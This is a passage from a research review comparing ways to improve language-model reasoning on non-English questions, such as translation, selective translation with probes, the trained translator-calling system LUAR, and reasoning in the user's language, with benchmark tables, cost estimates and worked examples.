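Translation closed less of the gap on the human-reviewed questions than on PolyMath in Yoruba and Zulu, but not in Swahili, whose PolyMath problems came with the benchmark. The PolyMath results for Yoruba and Zulu are therefore probably somewhat too favourable to translation. Translation still scored higher on MMLU-ProX-Lite. In Yoruba, the model scored 42.3 untreated, 31.3 with question alignment and 64.3 with translation.

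Kang and Kim adapted the rival methods themselves. They feared that question alignment's translation-only first stage would damage a model already trained to reason, so they placed the correct English question at the start of each trace and trained the model on the whole response. For TAPO, they added a stage of ordinary training before the reward-based training. The designers of these methods might have got better results. A developer who cared about Yoruba would also have included it in the training data.

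The length limit also affects the scores. Each response could have at most 12,288 tokens, and the untreated model wrote 9,251 on average, so many traces were probably cut off. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Kang and colleagues measured English scores of 74.7 on the medium level and 53.9 on the high level for the same model, compared with the 37.1 and 23.2 that Kang and Kim measured with the shorter limit. Plain reinforcement learning raised the English score on the high level to 29.3, perhaps by teaching the model to finish sooner. Some of the gains on hard problems may therefore have little to do with language.

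Results for Qwen3-8B were similar, with averages of 47.4 untreated, 45.4 with question alignment, 43.2 with TAPO, 50.1 with plain reinforcement learning and 56.2 with translation. Both models in this comparison are small, and translating everything can bring no overall gain for a stronger one. When Kang and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-20b on PolyMath's low level, the average went from 88.0 to 87.9. Scores rose from 78.7 to 86.4 in Swahili and from 81.1 to 85.6 in Telugu, but fell by about 3 points each in Korean, Thai and Bengali.

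### No test of encoder stacking

No published study appears to have tested encoder stacking against translation on a model that writes long reasoning traces. The newest stacking papers, by Li and colleagues and by Bu and Feng, use models that answer in a few lines.

Kang and Kim left encoder stacking out of their comparison. They argue that merging needs careful adaptation to avoid damaging a reasoning model, but the study they cite combined the weights of two language models. Encoder stacking usually keeps the reasoning model frozen, so the study's evidence doesn't directly apply to it.

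A more practical obstacle is the length of the training examples. Li and colleagues trained their system on sequences of at most 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's average response is 18 times that length, and training a connector on such responses means backpropagating through their full length. Developers could train the connector only to translate, which needs no traces, but for MetaMath that version scored 15 points below the complete method on MGSM. Whether a reasoning model would lose as much is unknown.

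### Detecting that a model has misread a question

Translation helps in some languages but has no effect or does slight harm in others, so several groups have tried to use it only where it is needed. This requires a way to tell when the model has misread the question.

Signs of misunderstanding often appear in the trace. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the task, written in Korean, is to calculate how much a candle shortens between 1:00 and 5:00 in the afternoon if it gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour. Qwen3-1.7B misread "every hour" as "every minute" and calculated 480 centimetres instead of 8. Its trace includes a comment that this seems like a lot and a question about whether it had misunderstood.

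The final response rarely mentions such doubts. Kang and Kim give a Swahili example in which two sisters adopt 7 kittens and their two cats then have litters. One cat has three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted, and the other has 12, so the family has 7 + 21 + 12 = 40 kittens. In its trace, gpt-oss-20b considered several readings of the Swahili wording. It then tripled 12 instead of 7 and confidently answered 55.

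Kang and colleagues turned this into a classification problem. They took the questions a model answered correctly either directly or with the correct English version, and labelled those it got right only with the English version as understanding failures. They left out questions the model got wrong both ways, because those don't show whether language caused the error.

They then compared ways of detecting the failures. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged questions that are real failures with the share of real failures that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 100.

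| Signal | Qwen3-4B, PolyMath low | Qwen3-4B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | gpt-oss-20b, PolyMath low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess at each language's failure rate | 41.0 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| The model's own judgment after its trace | 36.7 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini's judgment of the trace | 55.7 | 20.1 | 7.8 |
| Average probability of the tokens written | 50.7 | 34.6 | 24.7 |
| Trained text classifier | 65.9 | 30.1 | 34.8 |
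| Trained probe | 63.7 | 44.5 | 34.5 |

The probe is a small network that takes the hidden state of the trace's last token as input. The two trained detectors did best overall, though no detector was very accurate. Asking the model whether it had understood the question was worse than guessing on PolyMath. Detection was also much harder for gpt-oss-20b, which misreads fewer questions, so there are fewer failures to find.

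### Selective translation with a separate detector

Kang and colleagues built selective translation on the probe. The model first answers the original question in full. If the probe flags a failure, the system discards that answer, gets an English version from GPT-4.1, places it at the start of a new trace and lets the model try again. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on PolyMath's low level:

| Language | Untreated | Selective translation | Share translated | Every question translated |
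|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 96.3 | 1.6% | 96.0 |
| Korean | 90.7 | 91.5 | 5.9% | 92.5 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 86.7 | 26.1% | 90.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 77.1 | 37.9% | 80.5 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 81.3 | 86.4% | 85.3 |
| Average of ten | 81.1 | 88.0 | 19.3% | 89.4 |

Translating a fifth of the questions gave 83% of the gain from translating them all. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, where the probe was less accurate, selective translation gave only 42% of the gain from full translation. Scores there were 72.7 without translation, 74.3 with selective translation and 76.5 with full translation.

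The system can run its probe before the trace is finished. It averaged 87.6 on PolyMath's low level when the probe used only the first 2,048 tokens, and 86.5 when it used only the first 512.

Selective translation did worse when Kang and Kim trained its probe on different data. The original probe for PolyMath was trained on MGSM, whose grade-school problems closely resemble the test. Kang and Kim trained theirs on the DeepScaleR problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, and selective translation reached only 52.5 in Swahili on the low level. On the high level with Qwen3-8B, it sent 63.5% of the English questions to the translator. The probe may have been reacting to hard problems, or to traces that hit the length limit, rather than to misreading.

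### Choosing the language without training

Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, tried to choose the language mode without any training. They used multiple-choice questions and made the models answer immediately, without a reasoning trace. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy in their low-resource group, Urdu and Yoruba, on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, and on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

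| Prompt | Belebele | MMLU-ProX-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 46.0 | 28.6 |
| English only | 85.4 | 35.9 |
| Both versions | 81.7 | 44.6 |

The best prompt depended on the test. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, giving the model the question in both its original language and English also raised the average for the high-resource languages from 37.8 to 45.1, although English alone did not help there. Some of the gain may therefore come from repeating the question.

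One method first has the model answer the original question. It then estimates how far the model's confidence can be trusted, using the layers where confidence best matches accuracy on a small set of trial questions. If the answer looks unreliable, the method adds the English version of the question. Its reported accuracy gains in low-resource languages are 25% to 37.7%. However, a signal taken from an immediate answer may not work for a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering.

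### LUAR: training the model to call a translator

Kang and Kim's own system, LUAR, has the reasoning model itself choose when to translate, without a separate detector or a second attempt at the question. When the model judges that it can't reliably understand a question, it writes a translation request containing the original question in its trace. The software sends the question to GPT-4.1 and inserts the English version into the trace, and the model continues from there.

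Training needs to know for which questions translation is useful. For each question q, the researchers sample four responses to the original and four with the correct English version in the trace. If d(q) and t(q) are the shares of right answers without and with the English version, the usefulness label is:

u(q) = 1 if t(q) ≥ d(q) + 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Four samples per condition make this label noisy. If a model solves a question half the time whether or not it has the English version, u(q) will be 1 by chance about 14% of the time (37 of 256 cases).

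The first training stage teaches the model that it can call the translator. For each question, the researchers pick the condition with more right answers, preferring the direct one in a tie, and train the model on one of its correct responses. The second stage uses GRPO with eight responses per question. The reward depends on the answer, the call and the label:

| Answer | Translator called | u(q) | Reward |
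|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 1 | 1.1 |
| Right | No | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Right | Yes | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Yes or no | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Suppose the Swahili kitten problem is a training question, and the model solves it in one of four direct attempts and in all four attempts with the English version. Then t − d = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so u = 1, and the model trains on a response that calls the translator in the first stage.

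In the second stage, suppose four of the eight responses call the translator and are right, for a reward of 1.1 each, one is right without it, for a reward of 1, and three are wrong without it, for a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.52. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.81 for each successful call, +0.62 for the right direct answer and −1.29 for each wrong answer.

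Now suppose the model reads the Arabic version easily, so u = 0 and all eight responses are right, three of them after a call. The reward is 1 for the five responses without a call and 0.9 for the three with one. The standard deviation is only 0.048, so the unnecessary calls also get −1.29, the same as the wrong answers in the Swahili group. A difference of 0.1 is therefore enough to strongly discourage unnecessary calls when the responses don't differ in any other way.

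### What happens when the reward ignores usefulness

Kang and Kim kept the same first stage and changed the reward in the second. The last column gives the average of the F1 scores for calling and for not calling, which measures how well the model's calls matched usefulness labels computed for the finished model.

| Second stage | Average accuracy | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 71.9 |
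| Reward for the right answer only | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 for every successful call | 50.3 | 70.6 |
| LUAR's reward | 54.4 | 78.3 |

When rewarded only for right answers, the model called the translator more and more often as training went on. This made sense because the translator always returned the correct English question and calls carried no penalty. The fixed penalty suppressed calls, including useful ones. LUAR's reward improved the choice of questions to translate by more than 7 points, but it added only 1.3 points of accuracy over the reward for right answers.

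### Does LUAR do more than recognise the language?

LUAR averaged 54.4 on Qwen3-4B while translating 20.3% of the questions, compared with 55.4 when all of them were translated. It scored 56.3 in Yoruba and 87.2 in Zulu on PolyMath's low-difficulty questions, although its training included neither language.

Kang and Kim checked whether LUAR reacts to individual questions or only to their language. They compared two groups of questions. In all four attempts, the untreated model solved the first group only with the English version and the second group directly. LUAR translated 61.3% of the first group and 22.8% of the second in Yoruba, and 94.3% and 59.0% in Zulu. So it distinguishes between questions in the same language, but still translates many that the untreated model can solve directly.

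LUAR almost never calls the translator outside Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. In the other languages, the model solved 66 questions only with the English version, and LUAR translated 2 of them. The loss was largest in Telugu, where LUAR scored 68.0 on the low level, compared with 81.9 for full translation.

A fixed rule that translates only the Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu questions would behave similarly. Its score can be calculated from the published scores for full translation in those three languages and the untreated model's scores in the other seven. The table compares its average score over the four test sets with those of the other options.

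| Method | Qwen3-4B | Share translated, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 44.9 | 0% | 47.4 |
| Model offered a translator tool, no training | 48.7 | 9.9% | 46.5 |
| Selective translation | 52.7 | 35.5% | 55.2 |
| LUAR | 54.4 | 20.3% | 54.3 |
| Fixed rule for three languages | 53.7 | 30% | 54.9 |
| Every question translated | 55.4 | 100% | 56.2 |

Without any training, the fixed rule comes within a point of LUAR on the smaller model and slightly beats it on the larger one. Selective translation also beats LUAR on Qwen3-8B. Simply offering the model a translator helps little, and on Qwen3-8B it lowers the average score.

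LUAR's lead over the rule on Qwen3-4B comes from the medium and high levels. LUAR never translates English, so the rise in its English score on the high level, from 23.2 to 30.9, comes from the reinforcement learning. On the low level and on MMLU-ProX-Lite, the rule scores about 2 points higher.

Kang and Kim point out that a rule based on language needs an estimate of how much translation helps in each language, whereas LUAR worked in Yoruba and Zulu without such estimates. The rule in the table was also chosen with the results already known. But the three languages are the ones in which the untreated model scored lowest, so an operator could identify them with a short trial.

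### Cost and latency

Kang and Kim estimated the cost of each method per 1,000 questions for Qwen3-4B, using prices of $0.20 per million tokens for the reasoning model and, for GPT-4.1, $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens.

| Method | Seconds per question | Reasoning | Translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 11.8 | $1.91 | $0 | $1.91 |
| Selective translation | 14.1 | $2.27 | $0.73 | $3.00 |
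| Every question translated | 12.0 | $2.00 | $1.84 | $3.85 |
| LUAR | 9.3 | $1.42 | $0.36 | $1.78 |

Selective translation costs less than translating everything, but it is slower because the model solves each flagged question twice. The probe takes less than a hundredth of a second. Kang and colleagues, using other hardware, found that the second attempts raised the average time from 2.45 to 3.30 seconds on PolyMath's low level and from 9.27 to 13.1 seconds on MMLU-ProX-Lite. Detecting failures early would reduce the added time, because the model could stop its first attempt after about 2,000 tokens.

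LUAR costs less than even the untreated model, but mostly because its responses are shorter, averaging 6,623 tokens instead of 9,251. With responses as long as the untreated model's, LUAR would cost $2.30 per 1,000 questions, still well below the $3.85 for full translation. Training it took about 18 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors for Qwen3-4B and 27 hours for Qwen3-8B.

The share of the bill that selective translation saves depends on the price of the reasoning model. With Qwen3-4B, translating every question roughly doubles the bill. If the model cost ten times as much per token and wrote equally long traces, reasoning would cost about $20 per 1,000 questions, and translating all of them would add about 9%.

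## What is lost when the reasoning runs in English?

Translation and multilingual alignment both usually leave the reasoning trace in English. The English version of a question may omit or change part of the original, whether a translator writes it or the model writes it in its own trace. A better translator fixes translation errors, but the user may still be unable to read the trace, and the model might still have reasoned better in the user's language.

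### How many wrong answers come from translation

Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, looked for translation errors in the English traces that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote when answering questions in other languages. They took the questions from MGSM, adding Hindi, Malayalam and Danish versions, and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that they translated into Danish and five Indian languages.

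For every wrong answer, GPT-4o-mini received the question and the trace and judged whether the model had omitted or mistranslated something in the question. The "lost in translation" fraction, LiT, is the average over four runs of

LiT = wrong answers that the judge blames on translation / all wrong answers

On MGSM it fell from 0.77 in low-resource languages to 0.30 in high-resource ones, by the researchers' grouping. On GPQA Diamond it ranged from 0.44 to 0.33.

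In one Hindi problem, Mike has five pen pals and stops writing to two of them. The other three each send him two five-page letters a week, and he does the same in return. At six minutes a page, he writes for 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours. Reasoning in English, the model took the Hindi to mean that Mike sends two letters in all and answered 2 hours, but it answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi. The test may be partly at fault, because the Hindi sentence is a translation from English and can also mean simply that they send two letters a week.

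LiT is the share of a model's errors that come from translation, so the number of questions lost also depends on how many errors the model makes. Suppose a model gets 80% of MGSM's 250 problems right in Swahili and 96% in German. With a LiT of 0.77, translation would account for about 38 of the 50 Swahili errors, or 15% of all the questions. With a LiT of 0.30, it would account for 3 of the 10 German errors, or about 1% of the questions. If a model gets half of the GPQA questions wrong, a LiT of only 0.33 means that translation causes errors on one question in six, a larger share than in the Swahili example. LiT also rises when a model improves at mathematics but reads no better, because fewer other errors remain.

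The judge was fairly reliable. Native speakers labelled 150 of the same traces in Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali and agreed with it on 77% of them. Its false alarms and misses were about equally common, so the overall fraction should be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. But the judge and the native speakers decided only whether something had gone missing. Saji and colleagues describe these cases as errors that reasoning in the question's language would have avoided, which the judge was not instructed to check. Some of the problems may have been too hard for the model in any language.

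They also made six open models reason in the language of the question by starting each trace with a translated phrase such as "let me think step by step". Reasoning in English was generally more accurate, despite its translation errors. Its advantage was larger for lower-resource languages, and larger on GPQA Diamond than on MGSM.

### Why tests translated from English favour English

Translating an MGSM question into English largely restores its original wording. The subject matter of translated tests also favours English, as Cohere showed while building *Global MMLU*. About 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 questions from the original English exam, 50 from each of its 57 subjects, and marked 28% of them as needing knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

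Most of this knowledge is Western. Among the questions with a culture tag, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Among those with a region tag, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. The "culturally sensitive" part of the Yoruba exam therefore mostly tests American and European knowledge. A model has probably learned such facts from English text, so translating the questions into English should help. A high score on this exam, such as Claude Fable 5.2's in Yoruba, is weak evidence that the model knows anything about Yoruba culture.

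Cohere tested 14 models and compared their ranking on the full sample with their rankings on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. The average number of rank changes was 5.7 on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others. Differences in subject matter may partly explain this gap. Humanities questions make up 55.8% of the sensitive part and 10.1% of the rest, while science and mathematics make up 2.9% and 45.0%.

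### A pun that doesn't survive translation

Translated tests also leave out questions that nobody could have written in English. For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese write 1,055 questions from scratch, and kept only those that at least three of five leading models had failed. The questions cover grammar, wordplay, local customs, and mathematics that depends on local knowledge.

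One Chinese question asks for an idiom that explains, through a pun, why a shallower well is better. The answer is 好景不长, which means "good times don't last":

| Character | Pronunciation | In the idiom | In the pun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 好 | hǎo | good | good |
| 景 | jǐng | scene, circumstances | well (井, also jǐng) |
| 不 | bù | not | not |
| 长 | cháng | long-lasting | long, so deep |

A listener can therefore hear "a good well is not deep". In English the question becomes something like "Answer with an idiom that makes a pun: why is a shallower well better?" A model that receives only this sentence might reply "All's well that ends well", which puns on the English word but is the wrong answer. No translator can prevent this, because only the sound of the Chinese links the well to the idiom.

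A model can discuss in English what *jǐng* sounds like if it still has the Chinese question, so the English trace is not the obstacle here. Encoder stacking would probably lose the pun if the mapped vectors replaced the question, since those vectors encode meaning more than sound. Designs that keep the original question, such as MindMerger, might preserve the pun.

Fabbri and colleagues could not reliably translate the grammar and wordplay questions, which make up 475 of the 1,055 (45%). The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3-pro from 2025, correctly answered 75.9% of the French wordplay questions and 55.8% of the Chinese ones in the original language, so models can solve many of them without an English version.

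### When English helps with local questions

Native speakers fluent in English wrote English versions of the other 580 questions. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was about 10% higher in English on the mathematics questions but hardly changed on the questions about customs.

One of the mathematics questions shows why English might help. In France, a person can buy a house *en viager* by paying a lump sum, called the *bouquet*, and then a monthly amount until the seller dies. The seller may go on living there. In the question, the *bouquet* is €90,000, the monthly payment is €500, and the house is worth €150,000 in 2025 and gains 1% a year. The occupant was born in the year of the sixth Cannes film festival. The task is to find the age from which the purchase becomes a bad deal.

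The sixth festival took place in 1953, so she is 72 in 2025. After n years the buyer has paid 90,000 + 6,000n, and the house is worth 150,000 × 1.01ⁿ. After 13 years the buyer has paid €168,000 for a house worth about €170,700. After 14 years the buyer has paid €174,000 and the house is worth about €172,400, so the answer is 72 + 14 = 86. A literal translator could turn the *bouquet* into flowers, but given a careful English version, a model can solve the problem with only arithmetic and a date that is easy to find in English text.

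Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models recall the cultural facts in the mathematics questions better in English, but often lack the facts behind the questions about customs in both languages. The English advantage may be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed questions that most of the five models had answered correctly in the original language, which lowers the original-language scores, and they did not filter the English versions in the same way. The translators also conveyed the logic of the questions rather than the literal words, which may have made some questions clearer. A machine translator might not do as well.

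### Exams, summaries and users' requests

In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three conditions to separate the effect of translation from that of reasoning in English. They tested two models that are strong in Chinese, Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, in Chinese only. The tasks included MKQA, a set of short factual questions translated from English, and XL-Sum, which asks for summaries of news articles written for local readers. The models reasoned step by step in all three conditions, and Google Translate produced the English versions.

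| Test | Model | Chinese question, Chinese reasoning | Chinese question, English reasoning | Translated question, English reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Qwen1.5-72B | 83.2 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| MGSM | Yi-34B | 65.2 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| MKQA | Qwen1.5-72B | 35.8 | 34.9 | 45.7 |
| MKQA | Yi-34B | 13.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 |
| XL-Sum | Qwen1.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| XL-Sum | Yi-34B | 36.6 | 33.1 | 36.3 |

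On the summaries, Qwen1.5 lost about 1 point by reasoning in English and another 7 when it received a translation. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, which counts words shared with a reference summary. The English summary had to be translated back, and the translator may have chosen different words. On the factual questions, translation added 10 to 12 points for both models, while reasoning in English about the Chinese text added nothing. So whether translation helped or hurt Qwen1.5 differed between a test that came from English and one that didn't.

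Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with M3Exam, a collection of real school exam questions from several countries. They used its language and social science questions, including one about a Swahili proverb. Translation lowered the Chinese scores of Qwen1.5 and Yi but raised Llama 2 70B's scores in every language, because that model handled the other languages so poorly that even an imperfect English translation helped.

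They also took up to 100 real requests in each of ten languages from a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o judged that between 30% and 74% of the requests in each language needed local cultural knowledge, and it scored the models' answers. ChatGPT did better with the original wording than with English translations in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, but had mixed results in low-resource languages. Llama 2 70B again did better with translations in every language. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models read more languages well, so more of them may now do better with the original wording, as ChatGPT did in Japanese.

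### What it costs to make a model reason in the user's language

Reasoning models often ignore an instruction to reason in a particular language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open models on 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. A 32B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reasoned in English on 97% of the French AIME problems, even when told to reason in French. When told to reason in Japanese about Japanese questions, it wrote mostly in Chinese.

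The researchers forced the language by beginning the trace with "By request, I will start thinking in" and the language's name, translated into that language, and letting the model continue from there. The table gives averages over the 11 languages for the two largest models. A trace matches when it is in the requested language.

| Model | Test | Matching traces, instruction only | Matching traces, forced | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, forced |
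|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| R1-Distill-32B | GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

On AIME, both models lost a third of their right answers. On MGSM, the R1 model lost nothing, but it had already reasoned in the requested language on 94% of the problems, so forcing it to use that language changed little. Smaller models lost more on hard problems. For example, the 7B version of the R1 model fell from 17.4 to 8.3 on AIME.

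Models were more accurate when they reasoned in English, even when the question was in another language. Qi and colleagues cite *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong and colleagues, 2025), which found that models also do better on mathematics when a prompt makes them think or respond in English.

A forced opening sentence pushes a model into a language in which it has had little training to reason. The drop in accuracy may therefore overstate how much a model must lose by reasoning in that language. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B model on only 100 or 250 worked solutions each in Japanese, Thai and Telugu. It then used the right language more often, but its accuracy still fell.

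### Training models to reason in Southeast Asian languages

A larger training effort reduced the loss but did not remove it. In *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages*, Lim, Tjhi and Chieu (2026) trained three small models on 70,000 mathematics questions in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and English. For each question, the untrained model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer, and a translator model put the trace into the target language. They then trained the model to write the translated trace followed by the original answer.

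A second term in the loss compares the hidden states h of the two models at the marker that ends the trace, so that the translated reasoning leads to a similar internal state:

loss = L_next-token + 1 − cos(h_trained, h_untrained)

Lim and colleagues scored the same responses twice. One score accepts a right answer after a trace in any language, and the other also requires the trace to be in the requested language. These are averages over the seven languages on the 2025 AIME, where a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds:

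| Model | Any trace language | Requested language only | Traces that stayed in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, untrained | 41.9 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B, trained | 31.4 | 29.5 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 83.8 | 22.9 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 85.2 | 68.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 83.3 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 73.8 | 68.6 | 86.0 |

Training raised the 8B model's score in the requested language from 21.4 to 68.6, but its accuracy regardless of reasoning language fell from 83.3 to 73.8. Before training, it had reasoned mostly in English. Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy but still switched out of the requested language about 40% of the time. No model in the experiment both kept its accuracy and reliably reasoned in the user's language.

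Counting the best of five attempts also makes the new skill look more reliable than it is. On a single attempt, the trained 8B model gave a right answer with a trace in the requested language 47.5% of the time, whereas before training it gave a right answer with a trace in any language 68.6% of the time.

### Reasoning in Greek

The results for Greek suggest that the loss may come from the training more than from the language. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned four open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 Greek examples, half of them with reasoning traces. Before training, none of 1,000 traces about Greek questions was in Greek. Afterwards, about 98% were. Accuracy changed as follows:

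| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Common sense, before | Common sense, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.9 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 75.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.7 | 78.6 | 63.2 | 53.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 86.6 | 71.5 | 49.2 | 39.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 76.9 | 75.6 | 46.3 | 40.9 |

Scores on logic problems also fell for all four. Kirouane and Petrocheilos warn against reading much into any single drop. When they did one training run three times, changing only the random seed, the average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why scores fell in all 12 comparisons.

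A more likely explanation is the format of the answers. After training, the Qwen model often failed to write the final line that the scorer looked for. Counting only the questions where each version wrote that line, the model scored 96.0 in mathematics before training and 95.8 after, and in common sense it scored 82.8 before and 78.8 after. This comparison is rough because the two versions left out different questions. Further training with rewards cut the share of badly formatted answers from 24% to 2.5%, and the model still reasoned in Greek.

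The most direct test changed only the language of the trace, keeping the questions and the answer language the same, and found a difference of 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier comparison found Greek 17.5 points behind English, but its English set contained easier questions. Lasbordes and colleagues did find a moderate gap in Swahili, where their specialist with English traces scored higher.

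Greek traces can also use more tokens, since Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English with these models' tokenizers. The median trace of gpt-oss-20b grew from 396 to 640 tokens after training. Qwen's shrank from 1,788 to 586 because training made its reasoning much shorter.

### Which traces lead to right answers

Several alignment methods reward a model for reasoning in other languages as it does in English. Saji and colleagues' analysis of QwQ-32B's traces gives some reason to do so. The model set sub-goals, checked results and abandoned failed approaches more often when it reasoned in English, and it was also more accurate.

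Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, tested whether such features go with right answers in other languages. They collected traces from four open models in ten languages, on a corrected version of MGSM and on AIME, and made sure each trace was in the language of the question. They then measured 16 features, such as similarity to the English trace or the share of steps that check earlier work. For each feature and language they fitted a logistic regression:

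P(right) = σ(α + βz)

Here z is the feature's value in standard deviations from its average, and σ turns any number into a probability. They report the difference between the predicted accuracy at z = 1 and at z = −1.

Most features had the same relationship to accuracy across languages. Answers were more often right when the trace resembled the English one, and more often wrong when steps expressed confusion. But on MGSM, more self-checking was associated with higher accuracy in English and lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. A model that has misread a Swahili question may check more often because its results look odd, so this correlation doesn't show that checking causes errors.

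Ki and colleagues tested whether the features were useful by having the models write 32 traces per question and picking the one that scored highest on a given feature. On AIME, picking the trace most similar to the English one gave no significant gain over a random choice, but picking the trace with the largest share of steps that contributed directly to the answer raised accuracy by up to 10%. They had identified the useful features on the same questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. Picking by similarity also requires an English trace of the same problem, and a system that has one could use its answer instead.

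### Readable traces against right answers

Traces in the user's language are useful because people can check them. In the Korean problem about a candle, Qwen3-1.7B's trace contained both the misreading and a doubt about the result, but a user who reads only Korean could not have understood either one in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos stress that users can't audit or correct reasoning they can't read, and Lim and colleagues point to education, where a student needs the steps as much as the answer.

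Making a model reason in the user's language gives the user more wrong answers to check. With the R1 model, it lowered AIME accuracy from 25.5% to 17.0%. To make up for that, readers would have to find and correct about one in ten of the wrong answers, or about one in five with Skywork's model. That is a lot to expect on competition mathematics, but less on school problems, where the loss was small. These studies measured accuracy and the language of the reasoning, but not whether readers catch errors. A readable trace may also be incomplete, since models can reach the answer to an easy problem before they write out the steps.

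Another option is to reason in English and translate the trace afterwards. This preserves accuracy, but long traces are hard to translate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a translator tended to turn a trace into a summary, which would remove the hesitations and corrections a reader needs to see. Lim and colleagues built a system that checks each translated trace and tries again up to ten times. In a smaller trial with three languages, the 8B model solved 80.0% of the AIME problems after training on these checked translations, compared with 56.7% after training on unchecked ones. If a user needs only an explanation of the result, a system such as XBridge could write the final answer in their language and leave the trace in English.
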